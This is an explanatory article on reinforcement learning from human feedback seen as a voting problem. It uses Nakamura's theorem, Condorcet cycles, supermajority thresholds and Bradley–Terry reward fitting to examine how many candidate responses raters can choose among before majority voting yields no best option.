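# How many candidate responses can raters choose among before majority voting has no best option?

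## How human comparisons train a model, and when a majority has no best response

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known through OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, trains an AI model on people's judgements of which answers are better. Developers use it for qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a formula, such as the clarity of an explanation or the tone of a reply to someone in distress. People disagree about such qualities, so a developer who asks several people has to combine their judgements, which makes RLHF partly a voting problem. When a group votes on three or more options, it can happen that for every option, a majority prefers a different one. A theorem that Kenjiro Nakamura published in 1979 gives, for each voting rule, the smallest number of options at which this can happen. For simple majority, it is usually three. Should a developer treat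 that number as a limit on how many answers raters choose among?

### From comparisons to scores

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method (RLHF) into three steps. First, developers train a language model to answer questions, using example prompts (the text a user sends) paired with good answers. Second, they sample several responses from the model to each of many prompts, ask people to compare them, and fit a second model, called the reward model, to the results. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Third, the language model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers now combine RLHF with other methods, including reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer.

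Raters are the people who compare responses, though an AI judge can do the same job. In the most common layout, a rater sees two responses side by side and picks one, on the theory that judging an answer is much easier than writing a good one. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no middle and so forces a choice. Before training, developers usually discard the degree of preference and keep only which response was chosen and which was rejected. Lambert points out that the chosen response only has to be better than the one shown next to it, so it isn't necessarily good. In other schemes, raters rank or score a larger group of responses.

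To get from choices to scores, a developer needs an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, from a statistics paper of 1952:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are two responses to the same prompt, $r_A$ and $r_B$ are their scores, $P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that a rater prefers $A$ to $B$, and $e$ is about 2.718. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 0.69 for $A$ gives two thirds, and a lead of 2.2 gives nine tenths.

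The developer trains the reward model to assign scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison has a loss, $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$, and the developer adjusts the model to lower the average loss. The loss is 0.69 when the two responses have equal scores, 0.41 when the chosen response leads by 0.69, and 1.10 when it trails by 0.69. Each comparison therefore pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down.

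In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) write the goal of this final step as the average reward minus a penalty, which is $\tau$ times a measure of how far the trained model has drifted from the one it started as. In practice $\tau$ is small. As it shrinks towards zero, full optimisation leads the model to give only the highest-scoring response to each prompt, so it matters whether that response is a good one.

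The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for the rater, so each response has one score for all raters, and the fit treats disagreement as noise around it. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) lists this among the strong assumptions of reward modelling, since preferences vary from rater to rater. When raters are diverse, fitting the reward model does combine their preferences, but in a way that Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) call "rather intransparent or flawed" in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*.

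Suppose two thirds of the recorded choices favour $A$ over $B$. The formula fits a lead of 0.69 whether every rater leans mildly towards $A$ or two thirds of them always choose $A$ and the rest always choose $B$. More data of the same kind does not distinguish the two cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates a result of Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the different types of rater in a mixed group, and that doing so takes rankings of three or more responses. So a developer can have a good reason to show raters more than two responses, but three is the smallest number at which majority voting can have no best option.

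### Three raters and no winner

Let three raters each rank three responses, A, B and C, from best to worst.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A | B | C |
| Rater 2 | B | C | A |
| Rater 3 | C | A | B |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. These two-to-one majorities form a loop, so every response loses to another. Whichever response the developer trains the model to give, two of the three raters prefer the same alternative. Each rater's own ranking is consistent, and the loop appears only when the rankings are combined.

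Nicolas de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. Any population, however large, that splits into equal thirds with these rankings produces the same loop, with majorities of two thirds. A panel of fewer than three raters cannot produce it. With two raters, a majority means both, so a loop in the majorities would require a loop in each rater's own ranking, which a ranking cannot contain.

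Lopsided panels can also produce cycles, and then the choice among respectable voting rules decides the winner. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters: four rank the options ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. The Borda count, which scores an option by how many others each voter places below it, puts C first with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff drops the option with the fewest first places, here C, and A then beats B. Ranked pairs discards the narrowest majority in the cycle, A's one-vote win over B, so B wins.

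### Cycles, Condorcet winners and unbeaten responses

Writers on this subject often run together three conditions that differ.

A majority cycle is a loop of majority preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Liu and colleagues prove that any cycle implies a cycle of three. For example, suppose no pair of responses ties and majorities prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. If a majority prefers C to A, then A, B and C form a loop. If a majority prefers A to C, then A, C and D do.

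A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to each other response. There can be at most one.

A response is unbeaten if no majority of raters prefers another response to it. For rules other than simple majority, the definition replaces "majority" with "winning coalition", a group of raters large enough under that rule to place one response above another. Voting theorists call the set of unbeaten responses the core.

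A Condorcet winner is always unbeaten, but an unbeaten response is not always a Condorcet winner. If every response loses to some other response, there must be a cycle. Starting from any response, we can keep moving to one that beats the current one, and because there are finitely many responses, we must eventually return to one we have already visited. A cycle can also exist when some response is unbeaten.

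Liu and colleagues give a four-response example that has a winner despite a cycle. Each cell shows the percentage of raters who prefer the response in its row to the one in its column.

| | over A | over B | over C | over D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51 | 46 | 47 |
| B | 49 | – | 51 | 48 |
| C | 54 | 49 | – | 49 |
| D | 53 | 52 | 51 | – |

Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, but also prefer D to each of the three. A panel of three raters produces this pattern if everyone in the earlier table ranks a fourth response first. Someone who only wants the best response can choose D and ignore the cycle, so knowing that the preferences contain a cycle isn't enough to tell whether a best response exists. The cycle still matters for a reward model, which has to score A, B, and C as well.

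The other two conditions differ only when there are ties. Suppose two of four raters rank the responses ABC and the other two rank them BAC. Everyone prefers A and B to C, and A ties with B at two votes each. No majority prefers another response to A or to B, so both are unbeaten, but neither is a Condorcet winner. There is also no cycle. If the number of raters is odd and all of them give strict rankings, ties cannot occur, so an unbeaten response must win every comparison. If the interface has a tie button, ties can occur on a panel of any size.

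Indifference can even leave a response unbeaten when it is nobody's favourite. In *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity*, Kumabe and Mihara (2011) add a fourth option, D, to a three-person cycle over A, B and C. Each person prefers a different one of those three to D and is indifferent between D and the other two. D therefore loses one vote to each of A, B and C, but one vote out of three is not a majority, so D is unbeaten. It is the only unbeaten option, although it wins no comparison. Kumabe and Mihara also study a stricter standard, which removes any option that a majority finds inferior to something, even if the people in that majority disagree about what. All three people prefer something to D, so this standard removes D as well, and no option survives.

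| Panel | Majority cycle | Condorcet winner | Unbeaten response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three raters: ABC, BCA, CAB | yes | none | none |
| Liu and colleagues' four responses | yes | D | D |
| Four raters: two ABC, two BAC | no | none | A and B |
| Kumabe and Mihara's four options | yes | none | D |

Definitions of a Condorcet winner vary. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry defines it as an alternative that "beats, or at least ties with," every other, so A and B in the tied panel would both qualify. Liu and colleagues require a strict majority, as does *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025). The strict sense is more useful here because it keeps Condorcet winners distinct from unbeaten alternatives, which are the subject of Nakamura's theorem.

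### What the designer chooses, and what the theorem assumes

Someone who designs a feedback scheme chooses the number of responses, the number of raters and the rule for combining the raters' reports. Together, these choices determine whether at least one response is sure to be unbeaten. If the three raters in the cycle had needed to agree unanimously to place one response above another, no response would have beaten any other. The core would have contained all three responses, but the vote would not have helped choose among them. For a given set of raters and a given rule, Nakamura's theorem gives the number of responses below which at least one is sure to be unbeaten, whatever the raters prefer.

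The relevant number is the size of the candidate set, which is all the responses from which the developer wants to find the best one. This set can be larger than the number of responses a rater sees at once. For example, a rater who sees only two responses at a time may be helping to choose among nine.

A fair amount of work now applies voting theory to rater feedback, but there seems to be no published application of Nakamura's number to it, and the theorem does not carry over automatically. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, contrast elections with RLHF. An election has a fixed list of candidates, voters who can rank all of them, and one or a few winners. In RLHF the possible responses are unlimited, and each rater compares only a small sample of them, with no guarantee about which rater sees which response. The result is a scoring function that has to work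 on responses nobody has rated. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, observe that most research on RLHF as a voting problem nevertheless assumes a finite list of responses fixed in advance. Raters may not fit the voting model either. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, notes that their preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and can form cycles when the comparison is complex.

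None of this makes the theorem false. It does mean that a developer has to check whether a given scheme meets the theorem's conditions before reading a limit off it. In the terms of rater feedback, they are these:

- **A fixed, finite candidate set.** The responses in contention are settled before anyone votes, and there are finitely many of them.
- **A known, acyclic preference for each rater.** The developer knows how each rater compares every pair in the candidate set, and no rater's own preference contains a loop such as A over B over C over A. A rater may be indifferent between some responses.
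- **Any profile is possible.** A profile is the list of all the raters' preferences. The guarantee of an unbeaten response has to hold for every combination of acyclic preferences, however unlikely.
- **A rule defined by winning coalitions.** The rule amounts to a list of groups of raters that can decide a comparison, the same list for every pair. One response beats another exactly when all the members of some group on the list prefer it.

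## A panel that votes: how many responses each voting rule can handle

Suppose a developer asks each of the $n$ raters on a panel to rank the same set of responses. The developer places one response above another when at least $q$ raters rank it higher. On a panel of ten, $q=6$ is a simple majority, $q=8$ is a supermajority and $q=10$ is unanimity. This scheme meets all four conditions of Nakamura's theorem, so $n$ and $q$ alone determine the limit on the number of responses.

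### Why the overlap between coalitions matters

Under this rule, any group of $q$ or more raters is a winning coalition. With three raters and simple majority, the winning coalitions are {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} and the whole panel. Any two of these share at least one rater, but no rater belongs to all three of {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. The Nakamura number of a rule is the smallest number of winning coalitions that have no member common to all of them, so it is 3 for this panel.

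A group can produce a loop only if no rater belongs to all the coalitions behind it. Suppose one coalition places A above B, another places B above C, and a third places C above A. A rater who belonged to all three would have to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no consistent ranking allows.

A vetoer is a rater who belongs to every winning coalition, so no response can beat another without that rater's support. Under unanimity, every rater is a vetoer. If a rule has a vetoer, its Nakamura number is infinite by convention, because its winning coalitions always have a member in common.

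### The theorem and its proof

Nakamura, who worked at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, was already studying the core of voting rules in Nakamura (1975), *The core of a simple game with ordinal preferences*. The theorem itself is in a paper on vetoers from 1979, but it is probably older: Ishikawa and Nakamura (1979), in *On the Existence of the Core of a Characteristic Function Game*, cite that paper as forthcoming and date it 1975. Kumabe and Mihara (2007), in *Computability of simple games*, give the full statement, which in the terms of rater feedback reads:

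*An unbeaten response exists for every profile of acyclic preferences if and only if the candidate set is finite and contains fewer responses than the Nakamura number.*

The set of responses has to be finite because, with infinitely many, all the raters could agree that each response is worse than the next, leaving no best option.

**If there are fewer responses than the Nakamura number, some response is unbeaten.** To prove this by contradiction, suppose every response loses to another. Then each response has a winning coalition whose members all prefer the same alternative to it. Choosing one such coalition per response gives fewer coalitions than the Nakamura number, so some rater belongs to all of them. Because the set of responses is finite, moving from each response to the one its coalition prefers eventually leads into a loop. The shared rater prefers each response in that loop to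 the one before, so that rater's preference contains a loop. The theorem assumes that no rater's preference does, so some response must be unbeaten.

If there are at least as many responses as the voting rule's Nakamura number, there is a profile in which every response loses. Ishikawa and Nakamura prove this by rotating a ranking to build one such profile.

1. Take a list of winning coalitions with no common member, one for each response. If there are more responses than the Nakamura number, repeat a coalition to fill the list.
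2. Arrange the responses in a ring and give each coalition one step of the ring to support: A over B, B over C, and so on, until the last response over A.
3. Every rater is missing from at least one coalition. Cut the ring at the step which that coalition supports, and let the rater rank the responses in order from just after the cut. A rater who is missing from the coalition for B over C ranks C first, then D, and so on round the ring to A and finally B.
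4. Each rater's ranking now agrees with every step of the ring except the one at the cut. All the members of a coalition therefore agree with the step they have to support, and every response loses to the one before it.

Suppose that, of three raters, {1, 3} support A over B, {1, 2} support B over C, and {2, 3} support C over A. Rater 1 is in every coalition except the one for C over A, and so ranks the responses ABC. Likewise, rater 2 ranks them BCA and rater 3 ranks them CAB. These are the rankings in Condorcet's paradox, which is therefore the smallest case of a general method.

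When there are fewer responses than the Nakamura number, the panel's votes can't contain a cycle. If they did, the responses in the cycle would form a set, also smaller than the Nakamura number, in which every response is beaten, and the theorem rules that out. This is a stronger guarantee than having an unbeaten response, because one response can be unbeaten while others form a cycle.

A variation on the first half of the proof covers the stricter standard, under which dissatisfied raters need not agree on a replacement. Suppose this standard removed every response. If there are fewer responses than the Nakamura number, some rater belongs to all the dissatisfied coalitions. That rater would have to prefer something else to every response, including their own favourite, which is impossible. Kumabe and Mihara point out in their 2011 paper that this argument needs only that each rater has a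 favourite, so it still works if a rater's preferences among the responses below the favourite form a loop.

### Simple majority: three, except on very small panels

Counting the raters each coalition leaves out helps to find a rule's Nakamura number, because several coalitions have no common member exactly when every rater is left out of at least one of them.

The Nakamura number is 3 for three raters, 4 for four raters and 3 for every larger panel. With three raters, a bare majority leaves out one, so it takes three coalitions to leave out every rater at least once. With four raters, a majority means three, which again leaves out one, so it takes four coalitions. On any larger panel, a bare majority leaves out at least a third of the raters but less than half, so three coalitions are needed and are enough.

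The number is the smallest unsafe number of responses, so if it is 3, raters can safely choose between at most two. A panel of 10,001 raters has the same limit as a panel of five, so adding raters does not help.

Four raters can handle three responses because their votes can tie. Suppose three of them hold Condorcet's rankings, ABC, BCA and CAB, and the fourth also ranks them ABC. A beats B by three votes to one, and B beats C by three to one, but C and A tie at two each, which breaks the loop and leaves A unbeaten. With four responses, a loop is possible again. If the rankings are ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, every response loses to another by three votes to one.

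With two raters, a majority requires both, so each has a veto and there is no limit on the number of responses. Diss and Gori (2020), in *Majority properties of positional social preference correspondences*, list the same cases in which majority voting over strict rankings always has a best option: two responses, two raters, or four raters with three responses. Most feedback schemes that give several raters more than two responses fall outside that list.

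### Supermajorities

The same count works for any threshold. A coalition of $q$ raters leaves out $n-q$, so $k$ coalitions can leave out at most $k(n-q)$ raters between them. They can leave out everyone only if $k(n-q)$ is at least $n$. When $q$ is more than half of $n$ but less than all of it, the Nakamura number is therefore

$$\nu = \left\lceil \frac{n}{n-q} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. A candidate set of $m$ responses is safe when $m$ is below $\nu$, which is the same as requiring

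$$q > \frac{m-1}{m}\,n .$$

Greenberg derived the second formula differently in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives* (1979), first proving a similar result for a continuous space of options, such as possible tax rates and spending levels, and then deriving the finite case from it. Diss and Gori trace the basic idea of raising the threshold to both Ferejohn and Grether (1974) and Greenberg.

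An example with strict rankings shows why the formula makes a set safe. If ten raters rank four responses, at least three raters must rank the same response first. At most seven raters can then prefer any other response to it, so no response can beat it if the rule requires eight votes.

The table applies the formulas to ten raters. The fourth column lists the splits that leave a pair undecided. The last column shows how often the panel would decide a pair if each rater independently had a 70% chance of preferring one particular response to the other.

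| Votes needed | Nakamura number | Safe for up to | Undecided splits | Pairs decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 2 responses | 5–5 | 90% |
| 7 | 4 | 3 responses | 5–5, 6–4 | 66% |
| 8 | 5 | 4 responses | 5–5 to 7–3 | 38% |
| 9 | 10 | 9 responses | 5–5 to 8–2 | 15% |
| 10 | infinite | any finite number | 5–5 to 9–1 | 3% |

Raising the requirement from six votes to eight increases the safe number of responses from two to four, and requiring a ninth vote increases it to nine. The last increase is larger because the formula divides by $n-q$, the number of raters the rule can overrule, which falls from two to one.

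A developer can also start with the number of responses and use the table to find how many raters must agree. To guarantee a best option on a panel of ten, eight raters must agree when there are four responses, and nine must agree when there are nine. In general, four responses require more than three quarters of the panel, and nine require more than eight ninths. On a panel of 100, that means 76 and 89 votes. A panel of five needs four votes for four responses and unanimity for nine, while a panel of three needs unanimity for both.

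Ishikawa and Nakamura extend the theorem to rules in which the threshold depends on which response the raters are trying to place on top, and they derive from this a condition that Polishchuk had found in 1978. The candidate set is safe exactly when the differences between the number of raters and each response's threshold add up to less than the number of raters. Suppose a developer has ten raters and four responses, and distrusts one response, perhaps because nobody has checked its facts. If that response needs all ten votes to beat another, a threshold of seven is enough for each of the others. The differences are 0, 3, 3 and 3, which add up to 9, so the set is safe. With a threshold of seven for all four, they would add up to 12, and the guarantee would fail.

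### What a higher threshold costs

A higher threshold prevents cycles by leaving close comparisons undecided. Suppose four of ten raters rank three responses ABC, three rank them BCA and three rank them CAB. Seven raters prefer A to B, seven prefer B to C, and six prefer C to A.

- If six votes are enough, all three comparisons count, and every response loses.
- If the rule requires seven, C no longer beats A, and A is the only unbeaten response.
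- If it requires eight, no response beats any other, and all three are unbeaten.

Seven is the best of these thresholds for this panel. Eight would also prevent the cycle, but the vote would not narrow the choice at all. As the last column of the table shows, the share of pairs the vote settles falls quickly as the threshold rises. Even when each rater has a 70% chance of preferring the same response, a nine-vote rule settles only 15% of pairs.

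High thresholds also let small groups protect a response. Under an eight-vote rule, any three of the ten raters can keep a response unbeaten by ranking it first, whatever the other seven think. Under a unanimity rule, a single rater can do this. For example, a response with a factual error stays in the core if nine raters notice the error but a careless tenth ranks the response first.

When several responses are unbeaten, the developer needs a second rule to choose among them. Diss and Gori show that the Borda count works well with a supermajority rule. For strict rankings, the Borda order agrees with every comparison that $q$ votes decide, for every profile, exactly when $q$ exceeds $n(m-1)/m$, which is also the condition for an unbeaten response to exist. Suppose eight of ten raters prefer A to B among four responses. Each of the eight gives A at least one point more than B, and each of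 the other two gives B at most three points more than A, so A finishes at least two points ahead. The response with the highest Borda score must therefore be unbeaten, since any response that beat it would have scored higher.

Counting first places is less reliable for this purpose. The response with the most first places is also unbeaten under a safe threshold, but the count can't always order the rest. Two responses with no first places tie, even if all ten raters prefer the same one.

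Kumabe and Mihara (2008), in *The Nakamura numbers for computable simple games*, prove that a voting rule can handle three or more responses without leaving any pair undecided only if it has a vetoer. If a rule decides every split of the panel and has no vetoer, its Nakamura number is at most 3.

Their proof starts from minimal winning coalitions, which would lose if any member left. There must be at least two, because if there were only one, its members would be vetoers. The raters shared by any two of these coalitions form a group smaller than either, so that group cannot win by itself. Because the rule decides every split, the raters outside that shared group must form a winning coalition. No rater belongs to all three coalitions, so the number is at most 3.

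This rules out some obvious repairs. Suppose a four-person panel lets a senior rater, rater 1, break its ties. Rater 1 then wins together with either rater 2 or rater 3, and raters 2, 3 and 4 win together without rater 1. Those three coalitions have no common member, so the tie-break reduces the Nakamura number from 4 to 3. Giving an expert extra votes doesn't help either. If one of five raters has three votes and the others have one each, four of the seven votes always settle a comparison and nobody has a veto, so three responses can still form a cycle.

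A voting rule must leave some splits undecided to have a higher number, but that isn't enough. Simple majority on a panel of ten leaves five–five splits undecided, and its number is still 3.

The Nakamura number also can't exceed the number of raters if no rater has a veto. In that case, every rater is missing from at least one winning coalition, and taking one such coalition for each rater gives a collection with no common member. Five raters choosing among five or more responses are therefore guaranteed a best option only if at least one of them has a veto.

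More flexible rules face similar limits. Blair and Pollak (1982), in *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, consider rules that may treat different pairs of options differently. The rules must never produce a cycle, must follow any unanimous preference, and must compare two options based only on how people compare those two. If there are more options than people, every such rule gives somebody a veto over at least a certain number of pairs. Banks (1995), in *Acyclic social choice from finite sets*, derives a family of results modelled on Nakamura's, including a theorem of Blau and Deb on the existence of vetoers.

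In *Limits of acyclic voting*, Duggan (2016) measures how many people must change their minds to settle an undecided pair. With three or more options, a rule that meets the same requirements either has a weak dictator, a voter whom the rest can never overrule, or an undecided pair may remain undecided even after roughly a third of all voters change their minds in the same direction. For example, under a supermajority rule that requires eight of ten votes, a response that three raters prefer counts as level with one that seven prefer. Five of the seven would have to switch for the less popular response to win.

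### A guarantee for the worst case

All these numbers describe the worst possible profile and don't measure how often cycles arise. Ten raters who strictly rank four responses can produce about 63 trillion different profiles, and a candidate set counts as unsafe if even one of them is bad.

A bad profile can also gain an unbeaten response when just one rater changes a ranking. Under a seven-vote rule, none of four responses is unbeaten if three raters rank them ABCD, three rank them BCDA, three rank them CDAB and one ranks them DABC. A beats B by seven votes to three, B beats C by seven to three, C beats D by nine to one, and D beats A by seven to three. If one of the BCDA raters swaps the last two responses, only six raters prefer D to A, so D no longer beats A and A is unbeaten.

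The drawbacks of a high threshold, by contrast, are common. A panel that requires eight votes leaves every seven–three split undecided, even on prompts where a simple majority would have found a clear winner. The higher threshold helps only on prompts where the lower one would have left no unbeaten response. Whether it is worth using depends on how often such prompts occur, which the theorem does not determine.

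### Raters who are indifferent

The theorem allows raters to be indifferent. A rater who presses the tie button supports neither side, but the threshold is still a share of the whole panel, including those who press it.

The Nakamura number of 4 for a four-person panel applies only if the developer counts indifferent raters as part of the panel. Suppose three of the four raters hold Condorcet's rankings of three responses, and the fourth is indifferent among all three. Simple majority requires three of the four votes, and no response gets more than two against another, so all three are unbeaten. If the developer counts only the votes cast, each comparison ends two to one, and the responses form a cycle in which each loses to another.

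Removing the tie button would not raise the limit. The theorem still holds when every rater must give a strict ranking, as Ishikawa and Nakamura note, because the rotated rankings in their proof contain no ties.

### Choosing one response and ranking them all

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem concerns a harder task. Arrow wanted a rule that always turns the voters' rankings into a full ranking for the group, possibly with ties. The rule also has to follow unanimous preferences and compare any two options using only the voters' preferences between those two. With three or more options and finitely many voters, only a dictatorship meets these conditions. Nakamura's theorem concerns only whether some option is unbeaten, so a supermajority rule can guarantee an unbeaten option without meeting Arrow's conditions.

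Suppose five of ten raters rank three responses ABC and the other five rank them CAB. All ten prefer A to B, and C ties five to five with each of them. A and C are both unbeaten, so the panel has found acceptable responses. But the votes don't produce a ranking, because two responses that tie with a third in a ranking must also tie with each other, and all ten raters prefer A to B.

A reward model scores every response, so it always produces a full ranking, but a voting rule that guarantees an unbeaten response may not rank all the responses. The Borda count does, but it violates Arrow's condition on pairs. If a rater moves C from below both A and B to between them, the gap between A's and B's Borda scores changes, even though the rater's preference between A and B stays the same.

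## Two responses at a time: pooled comparisons and a single reward score

If five or more raters vote by simple majority, there is always a best option among two responses, but there may be none among three. This limit, from Nakamura's theorem, applies to the whole candidate set, not to the number of responses a rater sees at once. Showing raters two responses at a time, as most feedback schemes do, therefore doesn't solve the problem when the set contains three or more.

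Suppose a large pool of raters splits equally between the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. The developer draws three groups at random from the pool and gives each group a different pair to judge. About two thirds of the raters choose A over B in the first group, B over C in the second, and C over A in the third. The pooled answers form the same cycle as if everyone had ranked all three responses, even though each rater saw only two.

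A higher threshold also protects less against cycles when different raters judge different pairs. On a panel, a cycle can form only if no rater belongs to every winning coalition in it. When different people judge each pair, that condition is always met. Suppose a rater who ranks the responses ABC judges A against B, one who ranks them BCA judges B against C, and one who ranks them CAB judges C against A. Each vote is unanimous, yet A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A high threshold becomes useful again if each group is a large random sample, because its vote shares are then close to those of the whole pool.

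### When the winner meets the next response

A developer could instead run a knockout, in which raters vote between two responses and then between the winner and the next response. Three responses require two rounds of voting. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the winner depends on the order in which raters compare the responses.

| First vote | Winner | Last to enter | Final winner |
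|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | C | C |
| B against C | B | A | A |
| C against A | C | B | B |

The last response to enter wins every time, because the first vote eliminates the only response that could have beaten it. Both votes can have two-to-one majorities, so the result can look decisive. A developer who holds the votes in only one order never reaches the third vote, which would reveal the cycle.

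With four responses, a knockout can even select a response that every rater considers worse than another. Suppose three raters rank the responses ABCD, BCDA and CDAB. B beats C, then A beats B, then D beats A, each by two votes to one. D wins the knockout, although all three raters prefer C to D.

A Condorcet winner wins a knockout in any order because it beats every other response. Running the knockout in two different orders is therefore a quick, partial check for one. If no votes tie and the two runs produce different winners, there is no Condorcet winner, but there may also be none if both runs produce the same winner.

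### When two really is safe

Majority voting always leaves at least one response unbeaten when raters compare only two responses and the developer chooses only between those two. For example, if an editor asks a panel which of two drafts to publish, either one draft wins or the votes tie.

Some public datasets contain only one pair of responses per prompt, so the labels for a prompt can't form a cycle. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that this isn't a general explanation for why RLHF works well in practice, because developers of advanced models have collected comparisons among more than two responses per prompt.

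A second reason to doubt it is that the developer usually uses the reward model to score new responses, so the candidate set includes everything the language model might write, not just the two responses in the dataset. One pair per prompt rules out a cycle in the labels, but it provides no evidence about whether raters' preferences over the larger set contain one.

### One score cannot follow a cycle

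A reward model's scores rank the responses, possibly with ties. Liu and colleagues prove that, when raters' votes don't tie on any pair of responses, there are scores that place the majority's choice higher in every pair if and only if the majorities contain no cycle.

If the majorities form a cycle, no scores can match them, because A would have to score above B, B above C and C above A. If there is no cycle, the majorities rank the responses from best to worst, and the developer can score each response by the number of others it beats. The theorem doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry formula or any other link between scores and vote shares, so a different formula can't make the scores match a cycle as long as each response has one score.

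The theorem concerns all the majorities at once, so a cycle doesn't necessarily prevent a reward model from scoring the best response highest. In the earlier example, where D beats all three responses in a cycle, the model can still score D highest. The theorem also establishes only that suitable scores exist, and training may not find them.

### What Bradley–Terry fitting rewards

When raters compare every pair equally often and each response can receive any score, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks the responses by their Borda scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Let $B_y$ be the share of raters who prefer response $y$ to another response, averaged over the other responses. At the best fit, moving any score slightly up or down doesn't reduce the loss, which requires

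$$B_y = \text{average over } z \text{ of } \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_y-r_z)}}$$

where $z$ stands for each response that raters compare with $y$. In other words, the average win rate that the scores predict for $y$ has to equal its actual average. The predicted average rises with the score $r_y$, so a response with a higher actual average must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to Zermelo, whose work Bradley and Terry independently rediscovered. Siththaranjan and colleagues later restated the link with the Borda count for RLHF.

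So the highest-scoring response may not be the Condorcet winner, even when there is one. Suppose three of five raters rank the responses ABC and the other two rank them BCA. A majority of raters rank A first, and it beats both B and C by three votes to two. But A wins only 60% of its comparisons, while B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so B gets the highest score. The fitted scores predict that about 58% of raters prefer B to A, although 60% actually prefer A.

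Some people would defend this result because nobody ranks B last, while two raters rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring responses with broad acceptance over those that a narrow majority supports. They also report the classic objection that this can favour bland answers. A developer who fits a Bradley–Terry model has adopted the Borda count's choice, perhaps without intending to.

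### One cycle, three possible winners

The Borda result holds when the comparisons are balanced. If some pairs are missing, the scores depend on which ones. An example is the cycle in which two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

Dong and colleagues use this cycle to show why no scores fit. A two-thirds majority corresponds to a score lead of 0.69, so the three leads would add up to 2.08 around the cycle, but score differences around a cycle always add up to zero. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, each response wins half its comparisons on average, and the best fit gives all three the same score.

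Now suppose raters never compare A with B. In the fit, B's score is 0.69 higher than C's, and C's is 0.69 higher than A's. B therefore leads A by 1.39, so the formula predicts that 80% of raters prefer B to A, when two thirds actually prefer A. If a different pair is left out, a different response scores highest.

| Pairs compared | Scores, highest first | Prediction for the missing pair | Actual preference |
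|---|---|---|---|
| All three, equally often | A, B and C equal | – | – |
| B with C, C with A | B, C, A | 80% prefer B to A | 67% prefer A to B |
| A with B, C with A | C, A, B | 80% prefer C to B | 67% prefer B to C |
| A with B, B with C | A, B, C | 80% prefer A to C | 67% prefer C to A |

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) use the same kind of omission in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* to argue that the outcome of RLHF depends on which comparisons a developer happens to collect. Even if raters do compare A with B, but half as often as the other pairs, B still ranks first, with a predicted 58% preferring it to A.

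The training loss does not reveal the problem. When the data include all three pairs, the average loss is 0.69 per comparison, the same as for three responses that raters consider equally good. When one pair is missing, the loss falls to 0.64, the lowest any model can reach when raters split two to one. A developer who judges the reward model by its loss on the collected pairs would therefore prefer the model trained on incomplete data, although it gets the missing comparison badly wrong.

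Near-copies of a response have a similar effect. If a paraphrase of A is added to the same cycle, and raters treat it exactly like A and split evenly between the two, C beats both versions and its average win rate rises to 56%. B loses to both and falls to 44%. C now scores highest, although no rater's opinion has changed. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular problem for language models, which tend to express the same answer in many slightly different ways. How often each answer appears among the candidates depends partly on how the developer samples and filters them.

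### Errors without a cycle

So far, each response could receive any score. Actual reward models compute scores from features of the text, which limits the orders they can produce. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features and each rater also judges by a weighted sum. They prove that Bradley–Terry fitting, along with a wide class of similar methods, can fail in two ways:

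- It can score one response below another even though every rater prefers it.
- It can fail to reproduce the majorities' ranking, even when they form a complete ranking and some set of weights would produce it.

Both failures can occur even when the developer knows every rater's full ranking and gives all pairs equal weight, so collecting more comparisons of the same responses wouldn't prevent them. If the score for each response can instead be set freely, and raters compare all pairs equally often, the Borda result guarantees that when every rater prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score.

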